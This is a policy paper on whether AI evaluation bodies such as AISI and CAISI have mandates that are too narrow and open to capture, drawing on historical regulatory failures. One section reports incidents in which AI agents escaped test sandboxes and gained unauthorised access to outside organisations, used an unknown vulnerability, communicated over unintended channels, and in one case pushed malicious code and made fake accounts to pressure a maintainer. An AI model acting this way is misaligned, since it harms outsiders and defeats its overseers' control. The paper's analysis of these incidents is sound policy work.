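Sulfanilamide was effective against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, wanted to sell it as a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) records that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity before sending out 633 shipments. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, 71 adults and 34 children died.

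Selling a toxic drug was legal under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) act against false labels but did not require companies to test new drugs for safety. The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October, three days after doctors' reports reached the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The agency assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to finding the drug, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, but the remaining six gallons or so had caused all the deaths.

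The FDA's legal ground for its 25 seizures was the word "elixir", which wrongly implied that the product contained alcohol. The agency's commissioner, Walter Campbell, described the charge as "technical and trivial". As Ballentine points out, the FDA would have had no charge to bring if Massengill had called the product a "solution". It would then have had no authority to carry out the search, which saved many lives.

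Congress closed the gap eight months later with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938. The act required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Part II*, a page of the FDA's official history, notes that the bill had been stuck in Congress for five years. During that time, the FDA assembled an exhibition of harmful or worthless products that the old law allowed, including a radium tonic that killed its users and an eyelash dye that blinded a woman. Campbell also named dinitrophenol, a drug that was still causing deaths and blindness.

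Those injuries had not been enough to get the bill passed, but 105 deaths from a single product within about two months were. This suggests that scattered injuries are easy to neglect, because a narrow mandate gives nobody the job of looking for them and they rarely create enough political pressure to change the mandate.

### The horsepox paper, 2018

In January 2018, researchers at the University of Alberta published a paper on how they had made the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Tonix, an American company that hoped to develop a vaccine, paid for the work. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to the virus that causes smallpox, a disease eradicated by 1980. Biosecurity specialists worried that the paper would make smallpox easier to recreate.

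The United States had a policy for overseeing research that could help someone do harm, but it covered only federally funded work at American institutions on certain agents, and this project met none of those conditions. Wright State University's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC)* puts the number of listed agents and toxins at 15, and horsepox was not among them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's blog, *Risky Business*, pointed out that the policy would probably not have applied even if the researchers had worked in the United States with federal money. Removing one or two of the conditions would not have brought the project into scope, because it would still have failed the rest.

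The university's biosafety officers reviewed and approved the project, and the researchers said they had complied with Canada's national biosafety standard. Biosafety rules protect laboratory staff and neighbours from an accident, but Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the greatest risk came from the information in the published paper, which anyone could read.

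Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, considered the exemption of privately funded research from oversight a large and growing loophole. The exemption could also encourage scientists planning the riskiest work to seek private money. A mandate's limits can therefore affect where people do dangerous work, as well as which dangers officials see.

The first attempt to fix the problem was a 2024 policy with a longer list. The University of Georgia's *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* says the policy covered more than 80 agents and toxins and combined this list with reviews of research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due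 to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency, dates the new policy's approval to 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order and eight and a half years after the horsepox paper.

The 2026 policy depends more on what research could lead to than on which agent it involves. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) lists seven outcomes that can bring a project into scope if it could also have serious consequences for society. One is recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, so such a project can be covered even if the policy doesn't name the agent. According to *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*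 (Baer, 2026), institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must now report their privately funded high-risk projects too. A private project at an institution with no such money would apparently still fall outside the policy.

The wider definition is also harder to apply. Baer notes that institutions must now assess all their life-sciences research, and that scientists will often have to use judgement to tell prohibited work from work that only needs a review. By contrast, anyone can quickly check a list of 15 names. Evaluation bodies would face the same trade-off if their mandates, which now name weapons, described consequences instead.

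### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina, 2005

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the US government's response to disasters. It became part of the new Department of Homeland Security in March 2003, in the reorganisation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law that created the department listed its first three purposes as preventing terrorist attacks, reducing the country's vulnerability to them and limiting their damage, and mentioned natural disasters later in the list.

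FEMA remained responsible for hurricanes, but funding and planning shifted towards terrorism. The Government Accountability Office reported in July 2005 that 12 of the Department of Homeland Security's 15 planning scenarios were terrorist attacks. It also found that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for police, fire and other emergency services that year went to programmes focused on terrorism. That same month, the secretary of homeland security announced a plan to move FEMA's remaining preparedness work to a separate part of the department.

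Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. It killed about 1,400 people by the National Hurricane Center's 2023 count, though older reports give more than 1,800, and caused about $125 billion in damage. Officials had foreseen the danger. In July 2004 FEMA sponsored an exercise, "Hurricane Pam", in which officials worked through a simulated storm that flooded New Orleans and killed an estimated 60,000 people. They had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina hit.

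The shift towards terrorism explains only part of the failure. The Army Corps of Engineers had built the levees that broke, the city and state were slow to evacuate people without cars, and FEMA had inexperienced leaders and many vacant posts. FEMA had coped reasonably well with four hurricanes in Florida in 2004, when it was already inside the department, but it had responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was an independent agency that had spent years preparing for nuclear war. Its place in government seems to matter less than what its leaders and funders were preparing for, though two bad responses are a small sample.

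The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006 left FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security but returned preparedness work to the agency, gave it responsibility for all hazards and barred the secretary from substantially reducing its functions. An evaluation body could also come to neglect some harms without any change to its written scope. For example, AISI's work on human influence could remain in its research agenda for years while new money and staff went to cyber tests.

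### London Capital & Finance, 2019

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold "mini-bonds", which are loans from ordinary savers to a company in return for interest. About 11,600 people had invested roughly £237 million when LCF collapsed in January 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two successors to the Financial Services Authority, regulated LCF.

Issuing mini-bonds was not a regulated activity, but the FCA had authorised LCF in 2016 for other business, such as advising companies on their finances, from which LCF earned almost nothing. LCF mentioned the authorisation in its marketing, and many savers took it as a sign that the bonds were safe. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge, investigated the FCA's conduct for the government and reported in 2020. She found that FCA staff had paid too little attention to business outside the "perimeter", the boundary of what the FCA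 regulates, and so had not considered the firm as a whole.

This was mostly a failure to use existing powers. The FCA's advertising rules covered LCF's bond promotions, and the agency could have asked why a firm with hardly any regulated business wanted authorisation. A financial adviser wrote to warn it about LCF in 2015. When savers rang the FCA, call centre staff reassured some of them because LCF was on the list of authorised firms. The FCA did not make LCF withdraw its misleading advertisements until December 2018, weeks before the collapse.

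From January 2020, the FCA temporarily banned the mass marketing of speculative mini-bonds to ordinary investors, and it made the ban permanent a year later. The government also set up a scheme to compensate savers who could not claim elsewhere for 80% of their original investment, up to £68,000 each.

An evaluation body could mislead the public in the same way. Suppose AISI tests a chatbot for cyber and weapons risks, and the developer advertises that the British government has tested its product. A parent might reasonably assume that the tests covered children's safety. AISI does not certify any system as safe, but the FCA had not approved LCF's bonds either. A body with a narrow scope can reduce this risk by publishing each result with a list of the main harms it did not test for.

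### Loss of control in the 2025 mandates

The British and American mandates of 2025 differed on loss of control. Kyle's letter and AISI's research agenda both mentioned it, but CAISI's task list did not. An American model that escaped its developer's control would not clearly have fallen under that list unless officials treated the problem as cybersecurity, one of the listed examples, or read the "such as" before the examples broadly enough to include it.

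This difference soon mattered in practice. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also left test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

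*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which AISI published in October, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted.

*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, described what the incidents had in common. People gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little supervision, and the agent took steps its operators had not intended. One agent used a previously unknown software weakness to break out of its test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents communicated through channels nobody had intended them to have. Narayan added that some of the tasks were impossible as written, and that some models reached the real internet but still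 mistook it for a simulation.

All the incidents occurred during testing or development. An evaluation body that focuses on what the public could do with a released model can easily overlook this stage. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. A test shortly before release comes too late to address such uses.

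### What followed the escapes

AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated its own incident and published the results. It also began tightening its controls on internet access and monitoring its tests in real time. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, published advice in August on deploying agents securely. In Narayan's statement of 7 September, the government pointed to £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build the capability to respond to incidents involving agents. The statement does not give the split. AISI is to supply evidence as ministers consider whether to strengthen the rules on autonomous systems.

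Most of the US response consisted of proposals. In July, Stan reported on a bipartisan bill that would make leading AI companies build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use (*US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, 2026). Kelley reported in August that the Hugging Face breach had prompted the push for containment wording in the FRONTIER Act. A House caucus on AI safety formed in November with 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans.

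Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds made the proposal most relevant to CAISSI's mandate in October. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they asked for a larger mandate and more resources for the centre. They wanted it to write standards for the places where companies build, test and use models internally, and to test whether models can evade sandboxes. They cited recent revelations that hundreds, and possibly "tens of thousands", of escapes might have gone undetected at OpenAI for months. The centre's task list still does not mention loss of control.

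METR, a private organisation, investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that OpenAI tightly controls who may examine its unreleased models. Evaluators can publish some findings, such as those about catastrophic risks, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from discussing others. OpenAI, the company at the centre of the incident, therefore helped decide who would investigate it and what the public would learn.

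The contrast between the two countries doesn't prove that the British wording worked better, since AISI had been studying loss of control for more than a year and still ran a test that affected outsiders. But because the subject was already in its scope, AISI did not need a new mandate to publish an investigation or advise ministers. CAISSI's supporters first had to argue that loss of control belonged in its mandate. It should now meet even a strict reading of "demonstrable", but only because a real company was broken into.

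One argument for leaving the list alone is that "cybersecurity" in CAISSI's mandate already covers these incidents. Narayan said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them, which suggests that the main problem was poor cybersecurity and not a new kind of danger. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, also rejects the idea that the breach showed an AI going rogue, and warns that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes.

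"Cybersecurity" can fairly be read to include containment, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will test for it. A cyber evaluation usually measures whether a model can attack a target that the testers have chosen. Containment also depends on whether the model stays within its instructions and whether the staff around it notice when it does not. A government that reads "cybersecurity" this broadly can say so in the mandate. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta 2026), a commentary for the think tank CSIS, finds deep flaws in both the companies' security practices and the structures that oversee AI, so better security at the companies may not be enough.

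### Companion chatbots and self-harm

People talk to companion chatbots as they would to a friend or partner. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother's lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had made him dependent on it and failed to respond properly when he spoke of suicide. In August 2025 a California couple sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT. The claims in both lawsuits are allegations, and it is very hard to establish how far a chatbot contributed to any one death.

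This harm can fall outside a capability-linked mandate in three of the four ways. A chatbot needs no frontier capability to keep a lonely teenager talking, it affects people one at a time, and much depends on how the company designs and markets the product. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harms, but even a small effect on such a large group would matter.

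*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) explains why ordinary tests miss the problem. Developers mostly test their systems with a typical adult in mind, but 72% of American teenagers in a 2025 survey had used an AI companion. Dependence also builds up over months, so a tester who checks answers one by one can find each of them acceptable. Williams and Scurrell propose that outside bodies simulate users at different stages of life, employ expert red teams and monitor products after release. An evaluation body could do the first two with its existing skills, but for monitoring it would need data from companies on how people use the products.

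Williams and Scurrell also cite Stanford's AI Index, which counted 149 reported AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These counts are weak evidence about what a mandate should cover, because they depend on what people report, AI use grew quickly over the same period, and they do not show how many incidents required an advanced model.

Authorities acted at different speeds. In February 2023, a year before the death in Florida, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, demanded information from seven chatbot companies in September 2025, 19 months after the death. California then passed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. By the time the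 law took effect in January 2026, Character.AI had stopped open-ended chats for under-18s under pressure from lawsuits and publicity.

Britain's AISI cited self-harm when it set up its societal resilience team, so it at least studies the subject. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has no reason under its mandate to do so, although the best-known deaths and the largest chatbot companies are American.

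### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women and children so they appeared in underwear or bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

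Free image generators had been able to make such pictures for years. Grok made them much easier to get, because anyone on X could request one in a public reply. The result then appeared where the victim's friends and colleagues might see it. A test of the newest image models' capabilities would have found little new. A tester would have needed to ask what happens when a company puts an image editor with weak safeguards into a social network.

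Several authorities responded within weeks:

| Date in January 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacts X |
| 9 | X limits image requests in replies to paying users |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X announces that it is blocking such edits of real people |
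| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation under the EU's Digital Services Act |

These authorities could act quickly because they already had powers over X or over illegal images, and because journalists and victims could see the evidence. None of them needed an evaluation body to discover the harm. Still, most of the images in the estimate already existed when Ofcom opened its investigation. Ofcom could investigate X for spreading the images, but it said in February that it could not investigate how the separate Grok service had created them because of the way the Act treats chatbots.

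AISI's scope covered part of this harm, since Kyle's letter had named child sexual abuse. If AISI had thought of this use, it could have tested Grok's safeguards and warned Ofcom about them.

### When another body covers the gap

Defenders of narrow mandates can reply that no single body has to look for everything, and that a gap in one mandate does no harm if another body covers it. The reply is sound in principle, and it is the basis of the division of labour that Araujo and colleagues recommend. But the other body needs authority over the particular harm and some way of finding out about it, and it has to act before most of the damage is done. The cases differ a good deal on this:

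| Case | Who else could act | Did they cover the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | The American Medical Association could test and warn | No; nobody could require safety tests before sale |
| Horsepox | Canadian biosafety reviewers | No; they reviewed laboratory safety, while the main risk came from publication |
| Hurricane Katrina | State and city governments | No; a disaster on that scale needed federal help |
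| London Capital & Finance | No other regulator supervised the bonds | No |
| Agent escapes, UK | The National Cyber Security Centre | Partly, through advice after the first incidents |
| Agent escapes, US | METR, at OpenAI's invitation | No; it had no public authority |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Italy's data-protection authority, the FTC, California, the courts | Partly; mostly after deaths |
| Grok images | Ofcom, the European Commission and others | Largely, for images on X, though after mass production |

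Only the Grok case comes close to meeting the condition, and even there, regulators acted quickly but did not help the people whose pictures were already circulating. For chatbots, the condition was met much earlier in Italy than in the United States.

Horsepox and LCF are the most awkward cases for the reply, because in both somebody was formally responsible. Biosafety officers had approved the horsepox experiment and the FCA had authorised LCF, which made it easier for everyone else to assume that the danger was under control. A general responsibility for laboratory safety or for financial firms was not enough, so before a government relies on a second body, it should check what that body actually examines.

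The reply is also much stronger for harms that outsiders can see. Anyone could look at the images on X, and a bereaved family can find a chatbot's messages on a child's phone. But an escape from a company's test environment may leave evidence only in the company's records, and in the OpenAI case even staff may have missed it for months. Leaving such a harm to another agency is safe only if that agency has the access and technical skill to find it, and few agencies other than evaluation bodies have both.

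## Does a narrow mandate make capture more likely?

If only one public organisation can find a danger, a company or government that wants to hide it needs to influence only that organisation. Scholars disagree about whether a narrow mandate makes such influence easier, partly because they mean different things by "narrow". A narrow mandate can cover a single industry, a single task or only a few harms. Most of the scholarship is about industries and tasks, so it applies only indirectly to mandates limited to a few harms.

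### Theories of capture

Macey (1992), in *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies*, argued that an agency that oversees one industry is easier to capture than an agency that oversees several. A single-industry agency depends on that industry for information and political support, and if the industry shrinks, the agency probably shrinks too. An agency that oversees several industries hears from firms with conflicting interests, so a favour to one can bring complaints from another. Macey thought legislators sometimes choose the single-industry design because its openness to capture protects a bargain they have struck with the industry.

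This argument depends on how many industries an agency deals with. If AISI tested for twenty harms, it would still deal mostly with the same few developers, so a longer list would not make it a multi-industry agency. But a longer list would give more outsiders a stake in the results. Banks and the police already have reason to care about AISI's fraud work, and children's charities would care about tests of companion chatbots. These groups could object if a developer persuaded AISI to be lenient.

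*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) gives an argument for narrow mandates, provided the work is split among several regulators. It models a monopoly with private information and regulators who might hide what they learn about it in return for favours. The government can prevent this by rewarding regulators at least as well for reporting what they learn as the firm would for hiding it. The more a regulator's silence is worth to the firm, the larger this reward must be. If the government divides the work between regulators who don't share what they know, each one's silence is worth less to the firm, so the government can pay each a smaller reward.

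A simplified example with invented figures shows the effect. A developer expects to make £100 million by launching a model on time. The model is dangerously good at both hacking and biology, and the government would stop the launch if it learned of either ability. A single body that has found both can keep the launch safe by saying nothing, so its silence is worth up to £100 million. Suppose instead that one body tests for hacking and another for biology, and the developer gives each an even chance of staying silent. One body's silence saves the launch only if the other is silent too, so it is worth £50 million. In general:

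Value of one body's silence = V × p<sup>n−1</sup>

Here V is the value of the launch, n is the number of bodies with a damaging finding, and p is the chance that each of the other bodies stays silent. With three bodies and p at 50%, the value falls to £25 million.

The protection disappears if each finding would separately cost the developer £50 million, because hiding one then saves the developer £50 million whether or not the other is published. It also disappears if an official above both bodies can silence both. A government that narrows the mandate of its only evaluation body without assigning the remaining harms to anyone else gets none of this protection.

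Other scholars worry about broad agencies that have to promote the industry they oversee. Officials who must promote an industry have a reason to treat a bad safety result as an obstacle to that work, and firms can remind them of that duty. Many people blamed this conflict for the Minerals Management Service's failures. On this view, the danger comes from combining promotion with oversight, so a government could address it by removing the promotional task, without shortening the list of harms the agency covers.

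### What counts as evidence of capture

People often allege capture whenever an agency does something an industry likes. Carpenter and Moss (2014), the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. They define capture as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, which the industry intends and brings about. Someone who alleges it should therefore show:

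1. what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute;
2. that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. that the industry sought this change and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

They also distinguish "strong" from "weak" capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. The remedy for weak capture is to repair the agency, an option that a critic who wants to abolish it may overlook.

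Leniency alone does little to prove that a regulator has been captured, as a study of American banks shows. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, which let *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compare their ratings of the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. The state supervisors' leniency appeared to come from concern for the local economy and, to some extent, from a lack of resources. The study found no support for the popular theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

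Industry can also influence regulators without striking a bargain with them. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does because they share its background, friends and ideas about what counts as expertise. Evaluation bodies are exposed to this because they recruit from AI companies. Cultural capture might help explain why official lists of harms resemble the companies' own. But experts who sincerely agree about the greatest dangers would also produce similar lists, so the resemblance alone isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

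Carpenter and Moss's test concerns capture by industry, but the same steps work for political capture if the government of the day replaces the industry. The first step becomes harder, because voters elect a government partly to direct public bodies. A minister who changes an evaluation body's priorities has therefore not necessarily captured it, and a critic has to show that the change served the government at the public's expense.

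### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was narrow in Macey's sense. Congress created it in 1989, after a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly take deposits and make home loans. OTS supervised thrifts and the companies that owned them. Its funding came from fees those firms paid, which rose with their size, and a firm that disliked OTS could move to a different regulator by changing its charter.

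Lenders could also switch to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). In March 2007 Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, gave up its national bank charter and moved to OTS from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised national banks. OTS gained a large new source of fees.

Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, mattered even more to the OTS budget, paying 12 to 15% of the agency's revenue. In 2011, a Senate subcommittee investigating the financial crisis found that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008. Their superiors did not force the bank to correct its lending and resisted closer scrutiny by the federal deposit insurer. In one email, the OTS director called the bank his largest "constituent". The bank collapsed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank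 failure in American history.

Another thrift, IndyMac, had failed that July. The Treasury's inspector general later found that an OTS regional director had let IndyMac backdate an $18 million payment from its parent company to before the end of March, which made the thrift look "well capitalised" for that quarter when it was not.

OTS comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The public needed thrifts to be sound, the agency tolerated lending that its own examiners criticised, and firms could use their choice of regulator to get gentler treatment. It is less certain that pressure from firms caused the leniency. OTS officials also believed that banks could manage their own risks, as did many regulators who had no fees to lose. Citigroup and Wachovia, which OCC supervised, also needed rescue in 2008, and Britain's Financial Services Authority, which had a very broad mandate, had been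 equally trusting.

Narrowness still made the dependence on fees worse. An agency that collects fees from every kind of financial firm loses little income when one leaves, while OTS would have lost about an eighth of its income if Washington Mutual had left. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by abolishing OTS and dividing its work among other agencies, with most thrifts going to OCC. The act also made it much harder for a bank facing an enforcement order to change regulators. These changes addressed the narrowness and partly limited banks' choice of regulator, but OCC is still funded by fees.

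Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so they avoid the OTS's problem of depending on fees from the companies it oversaw. They have a milder version of its other problem, which was that companies could choose their regulator. A developer can decline to work with AISI or CAISI, give its model to a private evaluator, and still tell customers that outsiders tested it.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a much wider mandate. Congress established it in 1946 to put nuclear weapons and research under civilian control. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. In 1961 the commission put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the same commissioners still oversaw both tasks.

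The AEC's promotional task affected what it published. In 1957 it released a study estimating that a very severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. Scientists who updated the study in 1964 and 1965, when companies were planning larger reactors, found that the worst accident could be much more severe. The AEC did not publish the update, and the papers from it became public only in 1973, after critics demanded them under the freedom of information law.

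It also affected research. The regulators needed to know whether emergency water would cool a reactor that had lost its normal coolant, but the division that developed reactors controlled the money for safety experiments and gave priority to a new type of reactor. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water failed to reach the model core. Hearings on emergency cooling, which began in 1972 and lasted more than a year, revealed that some of the AEC's own experts had doubted its safety rules.

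This is a weaker case of industry capture than it looks, judged by Carpenter and Moss's test. Congress had ordered the AEC to promote nuclear power, and in the 1950s the government was keener on it than many electricity companies were. Some of the pressure came from politicians. Alvin Weinberg directed the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory. He recalled that in 1972 Chet Holifield, a leading member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, suggested he leave the field if he was worried about reactor safety. Weinberg lost his post the following year.

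The AEC also shows that an agency with broad responsibilities can cover a narrow range of harms. Power stations released hot water that could harm fish, but in the late 1960s the commission said its law covered only radiation. A federal appeals court agreed in 1969, and the AEC had to consider such harms fully only after a new environmental law and another court decision in 1971. A longer list of harms would have covered the damage to fish, but the commissioners would still have had a reason to play down reactor accidents.

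In October 1974 Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and development. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission found that the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator. The division had removed the duty to promote nuclear power, but most of the regulator's staff had learned their work at the AEC.

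### Design features that resist capture

Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argues that lawyers pay too much attention to whether a president can dismiss an agency's head, and that lesser-known features can also protect an agency. She recommends looking at where its money comes from, whether its officials can move to jobs in the industry, whether it has conflicting duties, and whether other authorities, such as American states, can act if the agency does not. She also stresses that an agency that can collect and publish striking facts can win public support against a well-funded industry, which usually has more lobbyists than the public does.

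None of these features requires a long or short list of harms. The two leading evaluation bodies have some of them:

| Feature | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Money independent of the companies it tests | Yes | Yes |
| No duty to promote the industry | Largely | No; it helps industry with standards and opposes foreign rules it considers burdensome |
| Legal protection for its head | None specific to AISI | None specific to CAISSI |
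| Freedom to publish | Publishes selected results; no law guarantees this | Officials halted its public model reports in June 2026 |

The limits on jobs are the hardest to apply. An evaluation body that refused to hire anyone from an AI company would rule out many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. A body could instead hire people from AI companies but keep them from testing their former employer's models for a year or two.

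CAISI is closer to the AEC's position than AISI is. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth, and *Transformer* reports that some members of Congress have considered moving it to another department for that reason. Moving it would not help much if it kept its duty to assist industry.

### How voluntary access shapes the work

Because access is voluntary, a developer can decide when testers see a model, for how long and with which safeguards removed. Testers who want to see the next model have a reason not to embarrass the company over this one, even if nobody threatens them. They may test for something less awkward for the company or describe a weakness in milder words. Such choices leave no record, so outsiders would find them very hard to detect.

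Companies probably welcome some tests more than others. A developer that lets a government body test whether its model helps people make biological weapons looks responsible and may get free help from experts with security clearances. But evidence that its chatbot discriminates or encourages self-harm could help customers sue it. If the body needs developers' consent to test their models, it has some reason to favour testing for weapons risks over discrimination. There is no public evidence that AISI dropped a subject to please a company, and a minister removed bias from its work.

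A capability-linked mandate also makes a body more dependent on industry, because it needs cooperation from the few companies that build the newest models to study what those models can do. A body can study companion chatbots, image generators or open-weight models by buying a subscription or downloading a file. AISI, for example, obtained its fraud findings on open-weight models without a developer's permission. In this respect, a narrow scope does make industry capture more likely, because it leaves a body with less to do if a company stops cooperating.

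Access also affects what the public reads. *Transformer* notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI but none found by CAISI. Developers are therefore willing to publish some unfavourable results in documents they write themselves. It is less clear why CAISI's findings are missing. CAISI may have found less, reported its results privately, or asked the companies not to mention them.

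CAISI's public reports have often dealt with Chinese models, including assessments of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, which a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites with approval. These models have open weights, so CAISI could test them without an agreement and criticise them without risking access to future models. CAISI is mandated to examine adversaries' systems, so the pattern doesn't prove that it was protecting American companies. But readers of those reports would still learn more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones.

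AISI's October 2026 report on the Claude Mythos 5 incident described serious misconduct by a model from Anthropic, one of AISI's closest collaborators. That is good evidence against outright capture. It does not rule out subtler influence, because the incident had affected outsiders and AISI would have struggled to keep it secret.

### The White House request of September 2026

In September 2026 the limits on AISI's access came from a foreign government. *Politico* reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

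The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior official gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Anthropic had already withheld an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI that month and said it was available only to a set of American organisations.

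The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries Reuters' summary of an 11 October *Telegraph* story, which reported that American developers could again give AISI early access. The often-quoted figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports, but the disruption probably lasted longer, since AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1. The administration did not immediately explain the reversal to Reuters.

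There was a reasonable case for a short delay, because a new model might find weaknesses in American computer networks that the US government would want repaired before more people could use the model. But the request covered all of AISI's tests, even those on harmless subjects, and it applied to a close ally whose testers had found flaws in earlier models.

This episode arose from AISI's dependence on firms that another government could influence. It doesn't fit either type of capture neatly, because neither a company nor the British government was steering AISI. A mandate covering twenty harms would not have given AISI the unreleased models, but it could have kept more of its staff busy with products already on sale. A legal right of access in Britain would have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House, though they would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

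By Laffont and Martimort's argument, the public stood to lose an independent second check. As long as both AISI and CAISI can examine an American model, a developer or a government that wants to hide a danger has to keep it from two sets of testers. If AISI sees the model only when Washington agrees, the second check depends on the same officials as the first. Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) points out that outsiders could not tell whether the still unpublished US testing framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments. The reversal restored access but did not settle that question.

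### CAISSI's directors, publications and reporting line

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. *Transformer* attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, which, as Mitchell explains, had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why. Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after about three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was to serve as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

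Publication stopped in June. According to Gizmodo's summary of the *Wall Street Journal* report, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who ordered the halt. They worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government.

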